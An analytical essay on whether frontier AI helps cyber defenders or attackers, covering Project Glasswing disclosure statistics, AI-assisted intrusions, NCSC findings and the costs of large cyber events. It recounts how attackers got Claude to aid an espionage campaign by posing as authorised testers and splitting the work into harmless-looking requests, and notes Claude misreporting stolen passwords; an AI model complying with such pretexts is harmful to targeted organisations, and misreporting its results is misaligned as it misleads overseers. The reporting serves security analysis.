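Project Glasswing is the closest anyone has come so far to testing what happens when defenders get a head start. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it and eleven other launch partners would use Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own code and on open-source software. The others were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries followed on 2 June.

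In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London studies the twelve launch partners and IBM. He collected every vulnerability published in the international CVE list since January 2024, along with records of which ones attackers had exploited. He then compared how disclosures by these 13 firms changed after the launch with how those by other firms changed over the same period.

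His main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei and Lenovo. Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from its models since September 2025, so none of them could join. A second group is 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel, that weren't members at the launch. Some of them may have gained access in June, so he ends that comparison in May.

The Glasswing firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms', rising by about 36 a month per firm from a starting rate of about 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. The typical time between reserving a flaw's official number and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms weren't simply publishing old reports. The increase included flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, as well as those that make a program crash,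 which AI finds most easily.

Mythos Preview probably caused a large part of this increase, but not all of it. Relative to the 26 non-Chinese firms, disclosures rose by only about 40 per cent, though that comparison covers two months after the launch and misses a much larger surge in the summer. The Chinese firms also lacked every other Claude model, so comparisons with them don't isolate the effect of Mythos. When Mosk allows for the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the increase he attributes to Mythos falls from about 120 per cent to about 63 per cent, although this adjustment is imprecise because some firms were already using Mythos in March. The firms' own teams account for only a third to two fifths of the additional disclosures. Outside researchers, most of whom presumably didn't have Mythos, reported many of the others.

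Some of the benefit may have reached other companies. Many outside researchers sell their findings to software makers, and after the launch they had to compete with the makers' own AI. Researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code then reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. Newcomers more than replaced them at the Glasswing firms. But the shift is small, at about one fewer flaw every two years in the Glasswing firms' code for each researcher who had specialised in it, and part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

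Software makers didn't take longer to fix the additional flaws. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to software makers, records when it reports a flaw and when a fix comes out. Mosk's figures rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent in fixing these flaws. Debian, Ubuntu and other Linux distributors also passed on fixes as quickly as before, typically within a day.

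But these figures leave out flaws that nobody has yet fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said in May that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month. Mosk's estimate implies that the 13 firms disclosed about 470 additional flaws a month, so they would need about 21 months to disclose 10,000. The two numbers cover different groups of organisations, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many flaws that his measure of repair times excludes are still waiting to be fixed and disclosed.

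### A smaller share exploited, but not a smaller number

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. This does not necessarily mean that the Glasswing firms' customers became much safer, because the number of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited did not change relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing firms together disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months.

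The share of disclosed flaws that attackers use can fall because more flaws are disclosed. If a firm discloses 100 flaws and attackers use two of them, the share is 2 per cent. If the firm then finds and discloses another 100 that no attacker is using, the share drops to 1 per cent, even though attackers are still using the same two flaws.

Growth in disclosures alone could explain most or all of the fall in the exploited share. If the number of flaws exploited stayed the same while disclosures rose by 120 per cent, as in Mosk's main estimate, the share would drop from 1.42 per cent to 0.65 per cent, which accounts for 0.77 of the 0.92 points. But the unchanged number comes from the comparison that ends in May, when disclosures had risen by about two thirds. An increase of that size would account for 0.57 points. In another of Mosk's estimates, which gives more weight to the biggest firms,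 disclosures roughly tripled, which would account for the entire fall.

The larger denominator therefore accounts for at least 60 per cent of the fall, and possibly all of it. The lowest of these estimates leaves 0.35 points unexplained, which is less than the standard error of Mosk's result (0.435) and could easily be noise. Mosk also attributes the lower share to "dilution" and calls the decline suggestive rather than established. Over three months, the decline is statistically significant relative to the non-Chinese firms but not relative to the Chinese ones.

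The probability that a published flaw was a zero-day, meaning that attackers were already using it, fell by about 70 per cent relative to the Chinese firms and about 60 per cent relative to the non-Chinese ones. This could mean that the firms were finding flaws before attackers did, or only that they were disclosing more. People often discover a zero-day because they notice an attack, whereas a flaw that a model finds by reading code is usually not being used in one. Adding thousands of such flaws lowers the zero-day share almost automatically.

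If the firms were finding flaws before attackers, the number of zero-days should fall, and so far it hasn't. The zero-day result therefore shows only that attackers were not already using the extra flaws. It doesn't show that they have lost any flaws they would otherwise have used. Mosk thinks such an effect would take time to appear, because attackers had largely prepared the zero-days of April to September before the launch. It would also be hard to detect, because the firms have only about four zero-days a month. If the rate had halved at once, there would have been about four in April and May instead of eight, but chance alone would produce four or fewer about one time in ten even if the rate had not changed.

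It is still good news that the number of exploited flaws didn't rise, because attackers had more to work with and apparently didn't use it. Each disclosure tells attackers about a weakness, and public exploit code for the firms' flaws increased by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. But the estimates are imprecise. For exploitation within three months, Mosk's estimate is compatible with anything from about 68 per cent fewer exploited flaws to 38 per cent more. For exploitation within one month, it doesn't rule out a doubling.

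One explanation Mosk offers is that attackers ignored the additional flaws because they have limited capacity and pick the most profitable ones. If so, the result may not last, because AI agents increase the number of flaws a gang can use at once.

The unchanged count also fits the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. In the invented program, if defenders doubled their effort from 0.05 to 0.1 while attackers stayed at 0.1, the attackers' stock would fall only from about 91 flaws to 86. Mosk couldn't have detected a change that small, so we can't tell from his findings whether defenders will eventually find nearly every flaw or never come close.

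### What the study cannot see

The study's biggest limitation is that Mosk observes when Microsoft publishes a fix, but not when or whether users such as hospitals install it. In the table above, that is the difference between the first column and the last. He acknowledges that his results concern disclosure and repair by software makers, not the security of software in use.

Anthropic also chose the firms, which are among the largest and best-staffed software companies in the world. Smaller firms might find just as many flaws but be unable to fix them. The comparison firms are Chinese, and Chinese law requires software makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they can tell foreigners. If the authorities had held back disclosures after April, the Glasswing firms' increase would look too large by comparison. Mosk looked for signs of this and found none. Chinese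 firms issued more of their own disclosures after the launch, about 62 a month compared with 46. But he can't rule out that the authorities withheld flaws that never reached a public database.

Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also arrives slowly. The first public sign of exploitation typically appears 175 days after a flaw is disclosed, but on the day of disclosure for the Glasswing firms. In the 12 months around the launch, Mosk had only eight flaws in Chinese products that attackers were known to have exploited within three months, so a few more or fewer could noticeably change the result.

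### Flaws that wait for a patch

The Glasswing firms employ people to fix their code, but much open-source software depends on volunteers, and there the backlog of unfixed flaws is visible. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the open-source flaws that its models have found. On 2 November it listed 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, 3,225 of them without an outside check. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12 per cent.

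That is an improvement on 22 May, when maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6 per cent, according to figures Openwall (2026) copied from the same page. But the number of unpatched reported flaws nearly tripled over the same period, from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic was reporting about 21 flaws a day, and maintainers were patching about three.

In May many reports were still recent and maintainers were overloaded. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from that month, notes that maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them.

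The 90-day period can no longer explain the delay in patching the flaws reported early. Even if all 629 patches repaired flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those 1,596 flaws (61 per cent) would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of these reports may be wrong, but false reports are unlikely to explain most of the backlog, because outside firms confirm nearly everything they check. Overwork probably explains a good deal of it, and maintainers may also reasonably decide that some of the flaws don't matter.

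Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number of patches in May "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. The company now publishes a dated, coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check the details against it. On 2 November there were 7,349 of these, so most of the 37,966 candidates had none. Another count of patches, by the security company VulnCheck, is lower, at 202 about five months into the project. Either patching sped up a lot in the autumn or the two counts measure different things.

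Anthropic's findings could also help show where defenders are on Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. When someone else discovers a zero-day in software that Anthropic has searched, Anthropic could say whether the flaw was already among its candidates. If 5 out of 100 such zero-days were, and Anthropic and the other discoverers search independently, then Anthropic has found roughly 5 per cent of the flaws in that software. If 80 were, discovery is nearly finished and the remaining problem is repair. Attackers and Anthropic probably find some of the same easy flaws, so this method would overstate how much Anthropic has found. Outsiders could confirm a match only if Anthropic had already published a fingerprint of the flaw.

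Money and control over the code seem to matter more for fixing flaws than the quality of the model. Anthropic reports that companies used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, far more than volunteers had patched using reports from the stronger Mythos Preview. Anthropic explains that the companies were fixing their own code. If that is the main difference, paying open-source maintainers would improve security more now than finding another 10,000 flaws in their code.

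Anthropic counts a patch once a maintainer has released a fix, and warns that this doesn't mean people have widely installed it.

### Organisations that adopt defences late

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that the usual debate about attack and defence describes companies like Google and leaves out most others. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result holds only if defenders invest as the threat grows, and many organisations don't. These "trailing-edge organizations", as Murphy and Stone call them, run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. Murphy and Stone cite British government figures showing that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in.

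Saving money on security may have been a sensible bet while skilled attackers were scarce, but Murphy and Stone, like Meserole, expect automation to change that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that breaking into a small manufacturer costs a criminal $5,000 in skilled labour and brings in $2,000 on average. The attack would lose money, so nobody bothers. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable, although nothing about the manufacturer has changed.

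Murphy and Stone add that catching up with today's best defenders won't be enough, because AI shortens the time between the disclosure of a flaw and the first attack. A firm that reaches the current standard in two years may still be too slow. They expect many firms to spend more only after an attack has hurt them, partly because customers bear much of the cost when a company loses their data.

Murphy and Stone's paper predates Mythos Preview, and the Glasswing evidence partly supports it. The firms that found and fixed the most flaws were already the best at doing so. But Mosk's data contain no surge in exploitation of the additional flaws, which we might have expected if attackers could already exploit late patchers at scale. Attackers may still lack the capacity, late patching may matter less than Murphy and Stone think, or the attacks may not yet have come to light.

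The British figures also probably overstate how many businesses are exposed, because a shop with no update policy may use phones and online services that update themselves. Such a shop is in effect in the first column of the table, while a hospital with its own laboratory software is more likely to be in the last. Automatic updates could therefore help many small firms more than advice to patch faster, although hurried updates can cause outages.

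### Countries without access

Access to the best models also differs between countries. When Microsoft uses Mythos Preview to repair Windows, a hospital in Brazil can install the same patch as one in Ohio, so countries outside the programme still benefit. They benefit less where they depend on software from local firms or from a company excluded from the programme.

The Chinese firms in Mosk's study had no increase in disclosures comparable to that of the Glasswing firms. If their products contain as many undiscovered flaws, attackers can still find them. Most of the flaws in Chinese products that attackers have exploited are in routers and cameras, which criminals assemble into botnets that can attack targets in any country. Keeping a powerful model from Chinese companies may make it harder for the Chinese state to attack, but it also leaves more weak devices on the internet, and nobody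 has measured which effect is larger.

Allies can lose access too. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost the models without warning. They argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of a country's cyber defence, and that foreign governments can't rely on access that the US government can withdraw within days.

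Few countries could train a replacement. The cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and two countries control about 90 per cent of the computing power. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, pool resources with their neighbours, and keep open-weight models running on their own computers in case the guarantees fail.

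The last suggestion is more practical than it was a year ago. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, could get part of the way to exploiting some recent flaws. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests this skill, compared with the roughly 57 per cent that Mosk reports for Mythos Preview. But it never reached the final step, running code of its choice, for any of the test's 41 flaws. Defenders don't need to write exploits as well as attackers do, because finding a flaw is often enough to fix it, and cheap models can already find some flaws. So a country without access to the best models probably loses less in defence than the scores suggest.

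Woodward and Rogoyski describe losing access to AI models as a future danger, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings. If a country's hospitals take months to install patches, installing them faster would probably prevent more harm this year than access to a better model.

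## What attacks in the field show so far

The AI-assisted attacks seen by British investigators also exploit basic security failings. By December 2026 there was good evidence that criminals and states were using AI models to break into networks, and reasonable evidence that this made their attacks faster and cheaper. It was much less clear whether AI had increased the total harm, partly because nobody was counting attacks in a way that would show an increase.

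### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic published the first detailed account of an intrusion run largely by AI, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, in November 2025. According to the company, a group it believed was working for the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. The attackers told Claude they were doing authorised security tests, and split the job into small requests that each looked harmless. Claude scouted the networks, found weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the campaign.

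Outside researchers were sceptical. Anthropic hadn't published technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other companies could have used to look for the same group and check the story. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that the attackers could get a model to do things nobody else could.

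Tentler's doubt looks less justified now that models have broken into Hugging Face and AISI's hardest range, but the complaint about missing evidence still holds. The percentage is also hard to interpret. If a model takes a thousand small steps and a person makes five decisions, the model has done nearly all of the work as measured by the number of steps, but the five decisions may have needed most of the skill. Anthropic did report that Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work. This made its product look worse, which is some reason to trust the account.

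### An exploit and a script

In May 2026 Google's threat intelligence group announced that it had found evidence, for the first time, of a zero-day exploit developed with AI. According to The Telegraph India, the exploit would have let attackers get past two-factor authentication on an open-source tool for administering computers, which Google didn't name. Well-known criminals planned to use it on many victims at once. Google believes that finding the exploit first "may have prevented its use".

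Google didn't think the criminals had used Gemini, its own model, so it had less reason than Anthropic to exaggerate what the AI had done (though it does sell security services). The case also weakens Marcus Hutchins's argument that most attackers won't pay to develop a zero-day. His argument depends on the price, which these criminals apparently found acceptable. But as far as Google knows, there were no victims. "Developed with AI" could mean anything from finding the flaw to tidying the code, so it is hard to tell whether the criminals could have developed the exploit without a model.

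In August US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device common in critical infrastructure. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, reports that the device had played a key role in a series of attacks on American water systems. In some towns the attackers changed the water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Around the time those attacks began, a British power plant shut down for four days after a break-in that the *Telegraph* attributed to hackers backed by Iran. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks had medium confidence that the same attackers were behind both, but Sabin doesn't report that anyone found the script at the British plant.

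Mueller explained that attackers might once have had to get hold of such a device, or study its manuals, before they could attack it. AI shortens that work. But suspected Iranian hackers had been studying American infrastructure and its controllers for a long time, so they might have succeeded without AI, though later or in fewer towns. The case is strong evidence that attackers use AI against essential services, but we can infer little from it about how much AI added to the disruption. The disruption was limited, and the British shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply.

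### Familiar weaknesses, found faster

The NCSC has a broader view than any one company because organisations in many sectors report to it. On 24 November it published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post on the agentic offensive frameworks behind much of the recent rise in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers combine these frameworks with cheap open models or with commercial model access bought from illegal resellers. Artex is drawing the most attention of these frameworks. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it, and it was reportedly behind an October attack that compromised the European Commission.

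Besides being fast and cheap, the frameworks search exhaustively and learn immediately from their failures, according to the NCSC. IBTimes UK reports that some of the incidents caused downtime and others gave the attackers a foothold for later. ITPro cites an example from the security company CrowdStrike, in which a China-linked group called Vapor Panda used AI agents to support attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days. ITPro doesn't report how many of them the group got into.

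The frameworks find mundane weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine lists default or leaked passwords, insecure interfaces between programs, and mistakes in the files that set up cloud systems. Many of these aren't flaws in a product, so no patch exists for them. A hospital could install every update on the day it came out and still be open to this kind of attack. Faster patching would therefore do little here, though it matters a lot for the flaws that Mythos Preview finds.

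The attacks are also noisy, because an agent that tries everything leaves a long trail of failed attempts. A firm can cheaply detect such an agent by leaving a fake password where no legitimate user would look and treating any use of it as an alarm. It can also limit how many requests each account can make, so that an agent runs out of time or money. The NCSC warns that attacks may become less noisy if the makers of later frameworks put more effort into stealth.

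### Why both sides cite the same finding

The NCSC had reached a similar conclusion in its annual review three weeks earlier. According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), the agency had seen no use of AI in real attacks that enabled a new class of attack. People who expect security to hold up can cite this as evidence that known defences still work, and the agency agrees that good practice could prevent nearly everything it has seen.

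People who expect security to get much worse can cite it too, because their argument doesn't depend on new weaknesses. Horne likewise says the rise in incidents he forecasts is "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

Both readings are right, because whether basic security could stop the attacks is a separate question from whether it will. Suppose 10,000 firms have each left a password in a forgotten file. If human attackers find 1 per cent of the files in a year, there are 100 break-ins. If agents find 30 per cent, there are 3,000, although the weakness is the same and any firm could remove it in an afternoon. If nine in ten firms remove it, the other 1,000 still suffer 300 break-ins, three times the original number. About 97 per cent of the firms would have to act to bring the number back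 down to 100. The disagreement is therefore about how many organisations will do the basics, and the NCSC's finding doesn't settle that.

The finding also covers only attacks that somebody noticed. Attacks that use noisy frameworks are probably the easiest AI-assisted attacks to spot. A state that used a model to find a zero-day and then moved carefully through a network would be much less likely to appear in the agency's data. Martin adds that David Chismon, who co-wrote the post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

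### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Two days after the NCSC published its post, the Department for Work and Pensions detected an attack on its systems. On Saturday 28 November the department confirmed that the attack was deliberate, according to Pylas. The following Monday Andy Burnham, the prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity "does indicate" the use of AI tools. Later in the same answer he went further, saying "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack."

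Other officials were more careful. Martin reports that Downing Street said only that the speed and nature of the attack "suggested" the use of AI tools, while Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, told the Commons that his department believed attackers had used them. The government didn't name a suspect or the agency that had made the assessment.

It may well be correct to infer from an attack's speed that AI was involved. If, for example, half of all attacks on large organisations that autumn involved AI, and 90 per cent of those were very fast, compared with 30 per cent of the rest (since ordinary scripts are fast too), then speed alone would raise the probability of AI involvement from 50 to 75 per cent. That is enough to justify the review of other departments' defences that Burnham ordered, but it doesn't confirm that AI was involved. Better evidence would be server logs that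 match a known framework, or records from the company whose model the attackers used. The government may have such evidence, but it hasn't publicly identified any tools or methods, and IBTimes UK cautions against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding.

"AI-enabled" is also a loose term. It covers both a person asking a chatbot to improve a deceptive email and an agent carrying out the whole intrusion, and Burnham didn't say which he meant. The first would add almost nothing to what people knew in 2023, while the second would be among the most serious cases so far.

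It is also unclear who the attackers were or how far they got. LBC's *Government minister refuses to rule out state involvement in DWP cyberattack* reports that the minister, Jacqui Smith, would not rule out a hostile state. The department had called the incident an "attempt" to gain access, but Smith said she didn't believe the access had "gone any further than it's already gone", which implies that the attackers gained some access. Some of the affected systems held personal data, though the department had found no evidence that anyone had taken it.

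The department restored Universal Credit accounts first. It said in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* that restoring everything too quickly could create a much bigger risk for customers. State pension and child maintenance accounts came back about a week after the attack, according to LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP*. Neither update identified an attacker or included evidence about AI.

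Ministers had some reason to prefer the AI explanation. An attack by AI sounds harder to prevent than one through a neglected password, and in January the government had admitted that it couldn't meet its target of securing every public body against known vulnerabilities by 2030. Burnham also used the attack to argue for human control over AI. These motives don't make the claim false, but the investigation he has ordered should count for more than what ministers said that week. If it finds only a stolen password and an ordinary script, one of the best-known AI attacks of 2026 wasn't carried out by AI.

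### What the counts can bear

People look at counts of attacks because a single attack can't show a trend. Orange Cyberdefense recorded about 7,500 cases of cyber extortion in the first nine months of 2026, more than the 7,100 in all of 2025, according to Adevărul. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 10,000 cases, 41 per cent more than in 2025.

That rise is close to what we would expect from the trend in earlier years, so it is weak evidence of an effect of AI. The count rose by an average of 36 per cent a year between 2020 and 2025, and for most of that time models could do little of an attacker's work. At the same rate of growth, there would have been about 7,270 cases in the first nine months of 2026. The actual count was only about 230 higher, and AI or anything else new could account for that difference, which is 3 per cent of the total. AI's share could be larger if growth would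 otherwise have slowed. The nine months also include only one month of the rise that the NCSC noticed.

None of the incidents Orange's team analysed was a fully automated attack run by AI. This is evidence that such attacks are not yet common, but only to the extent that the analysts would have recognised one. An investigator called in after a ransomware attack finds locked files and a ransom note, and may never learn whether a person or an AI agent ran the commands.

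The NCSC's own figures, in the table below, are stranger. The first row comes from TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns*, the second from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) and the third from ITPro.

| Year to the end of August | Reports received | Incidents the NCSC helped with | Nationally significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
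| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Nationally significant incidents more than doubled in 2025, while the number of incidents the agency helped with stayed the same. Nationally significant incidents then fell by 61 per cent in the year Mythos Preview appeared. Taken literally, these figures mean that serious attacks became rarer just as models became much better at hacking. The swings are too large to be due to chance, unless many of the incidents had a common cause.

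A change in how the agency classifies incidents could also explain them. In the 2025 review, the label applied to incidents with major effects on government services, essential infrastructure, the wider economy or a large share of the population, according to Comms Council UK (2025). Staff have to judge what counts as "major", so slightly stricter judgements could move dozens of incidents out of the category. Neither ITPro nor techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* mentions a new definition in 2026, but that doesn't rule one out.

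During the earlier jump, the most severe incidents rose by 50 per cent, from 12 in 2024 to about 18 in 2025, while other nationally significant incidents rose much faster, from 77 to about 186. This pattern would appear if the agency had started counting less serious incidents as nationally significant, but also if there had been a real wave of moderately serious attacks. Unless the NCSC publishes figures for all three years using one definition, neither the jump nor the fall is good evidence about AI. The latest count also stopped on 31 August, just before the "marked rise" began, so it can't be used as evidence against that claim.

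Horne has said that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026, about 75 per cent of them linked to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. This total can't be compared with the 204 nationally significant incidents of 2025 to judge whether anything has changed, because many of the infrastructure incidents were probably not nationally significant.

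Financial losses can swing even more. In New Zealand, direct losses reported to the national agency fell by 75 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, from $12.4 million to $3.2 million, while the number of reports fell by only 3 per cent, according to NCSC New Zealand's *quarter four cyber security insights 2025*. In the next quarter the agency dealt with three "highly significant" incidents, its first since 2021/22, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026). Numbers this small could be used to support opposite claims about AI's effect, depending on the quarter chosen.

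### How detection, reporting and sales distort the counts

Counts of attacks rise when people get better at noticing them. techUK reports that enrolment in the NCSC's Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to suspected compromises, grew by 52 per cent in a year. If the new members were compromised as often as the existing ones, the service would send about 50 per cent more warnings even if attacks had not increased.

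The new frameworks are also noisy, which can raise the number of reported cases without any rise in break-ins. If quiet attackers break into 1,000 organisations and a fifth of the victims notice, officials hear of at most 200 cases. If the attackers switch to noisy agents and three fifths of the victims notice, officials may hear of up to 600, although the number of break-ins hasn't changed. Some of the "marked rise" could come from this. Later, stealthier frameworks could make the count fall while attacks increase.

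Whether an attack is reported also depends on law and embarrassment. A firm that pays a ransom quickly has good reason to keep quiet about it. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will bring new sectors under regulation, and if those sectors have to report incidents, the number of reported incidents will jump in the year the rules take effect. Counting outages instead would be no better, because rushed updates rather than attackers may have caused several recent ones.

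Companies that sell security or AI see only part of the picture, and they choose which cases to publish. A security company knows most about its own customers. An AI developer sees what people do with its own models, so its count of misuse could fall simply because criminals had moved to open-weight models. Infrawatch, a cyber security intelligence company, found agentic frameworks running on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That figure is a useful measure of adoption but not of the number of attacks, because authorised testers also run these frameworks and a single machine can attack thousands of targets.

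### Data that would isolate AI's effect

Decoy servers would give the cleanest measurement. Researchers could put several thousand of them on the internet, give them the same set of weaknesses every month, and record how long attackers took to find each one. Because the decoys and the logging would stay the same, an increase in break-ins would have to come from a change in the attackers. Some decoys could contain hidden text that a language model might obey and an ordinary script would ignore, which would help distinguish AI agents from older tools. Decoys can't measure harm, though, and careful attackers may learn to avoid them.

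To study real victims, an agency could compare attacks that the frameworks automate with attacks that AI barely affects, such as theft by employees. Better detection and stricter reporting should increase reports of both. If monthly reports of the first kind rose from 100 to 180 after September while reports of the second rose from 100 to 120, then AI or something else specific to the first kind would have raised those reports by about 50 per cent (180 divided by 120). This estimate would be too high if detection had improved mainly for noisy attacks, which is quite likely here, so the agency would need to check it against the decoys.

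Investigators could also record AI's role in every case they handle, with "no evidence either way" as a possible answer. Without that answer, a count of AI-enabled attacks leaves out every case where nobody could tell whether AI was used, and the count will grow as investigators learn what to look for. They should record failed attacks too, because a rise in successful ones could mean either more attempts or weaker defences.

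Sudden interruptions to attackers' access to AI would provide another test. When police shut down an illegal reseller of model access, attacks that depend on it should drop within days and recover as the attackers find another supplier. A large drop would suggest that the attackers couldn't easily replace AI. If nothing changed, they might have switched to an open-weight model right away, or the model might not have mattered much.

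## How large could the damage from one attack be?

The damage from the worst attack could depend on whether it takes down many organisations at once, or a few that the rest can't operate without, and on how long they stay down. We couldn't work this out from a count of attacks, even a perfect one.

### Failures that come together

Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has a 1 per cent chance of losing its computers in any given week (these numbers are invented). If the hospitals fail independently, about ten are down at a time, and neighbouring hospitals can take their patients. The chance that 100 fail in the same week is practically zero. Now suppose that all 1,000 depend on one supplier, which fails in 1 per cent of weeks. The average is still ten hospitals a week, but all 1,000 go down together about once every two years.

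NotPetya is the best-known real case. Russian military intelligence launched it, according to *Surprising stats* by Tom Johansmeyer, a University of Kent researcher who studies what cyber disasters cost. The malware exploited unpatched flaws in Windows computers. It halted Maersk, which has about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, for a week, as BlueDot Impact's *How AI could enable critical infrastructure collapse* recounts.

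In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update. Airlines stopped flights, hospitals cancelled operations and banks stopped processing transactions, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). This accident shows how far a failure in one shared component can spread, but not how much harm an attacker could do through it. CrowdStrike wanted its customers to recover quickly, while an attacker with the same reach might try to destroy data or stop the repairs.

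Shared equipment can also spread physical damage. In October 2026 attackers reportedly used flaws in internet-connected refrigeration controllers to heat freezers in hundreds of French supermarkets, with some freezers reaching 50°C. The shops belonged to rival chains, and some reported fires, according to Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*. Nobody has confirmed that AI played a part. In finance, the International Monetary Fund worries that reliance on a few platforms and cloud providers could magnify the effect of any one exploited flaw, according to Diena.lt's *TVF įspėja apie „neišvengiamas“ DI keliamas grėsmes*.

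### Dependence between services, and slow recovery

Harm also spreads between organisations that share no software. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) describes a 2018 US National Infrastructure Advisory Council study of long blackouts. Even a hospital that gets its power back first may be unable to work if the water and sewage systems are still down. The council also found that people don't understand these links well, or know how long different services could run without electricity. Any estimate of a large blackout's cost is therefore uncertain.

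Harm can grow faster than recovery time. If a hospital has enough generator fuel for three days, a two-day blackout may force it to postpone some operations, but a six-day blackout closes it for three days, which is far more than three times the harm. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* warns that loss estimates can vary tenfold depending on their assumptions, including those about recovery.

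People who can run systems by hand limit both the damage from an attack and the time it takes to recover. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* describes human operators as a barrier that an attacker can't get past digitally and as a means of recovery. If utilities replace those operators with AI systems, they could lose both benefits, even if attackers get no better.

### Johansmeyer's record of past losses

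*Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) gathers published loss estimates for 24 cyber events since 1998 that each hit many victims and cost more than $800 million in 2025 dollars. Together they cost about $356 billion, or $14.8 billion each on average. By comparison, natural disasters did about $320 billion of damage in 2024 alone. Events up to 2004 account for 82 per cent of the cyber total, and no event since 2009 has reached the average. Johansmeyer concludes that economies can absorb such losses, and that governments should put more effort into recovering quickly.

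The table gives his figures for five of the events, in billions of dollars.

| Event | Published estimates | His choice | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig (2003) | 30–37.1 | 37 | 73 |
| MyDoom (2004) | 4–38.5 | 38 | 72.8 |
| WannaCry (2017) | 4 | 4 | 5.2 |
| NotPetya (2017) | 3–57 | 10 | 13 |
| CrowdStrike update (2024) | 1–5.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The commonly cited estimate of NotPetya's damage, $10 billion, comes from the White House. Johansmeyer chose it because he trusts the source, and he set aside a range of $3 billion to $57 billion from the research organisation RAND as an outlier. He says the remaining estimates are close, at $8 billion to $10 billion, but the $8 billion figure came from an offhand remark he had made himself at an insurance conference. The $10 billion estimate may well be about right, but its closeness to the $8 billion figure adds little support for it.

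Johansmeyer had to choose between two specialist firms' estimates of the cost of the CrowdStrike outage. He preferred the lower one because the higher one, $5.4 billion from Parametrix, didn't fit what insurers expected to pay. But Parametrix studied the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, so if its estimate is right, the worldwide cost was higher still. Johansmeyer's totals for recent events also vary. He put four events of 2023 and 2024 at $8 billion to $10 billion in War on the Rocks, and four recent events at $5.7 billion elsewhere. His latest figures for MOVEit, CDK, Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike add up to $5.3 billion.

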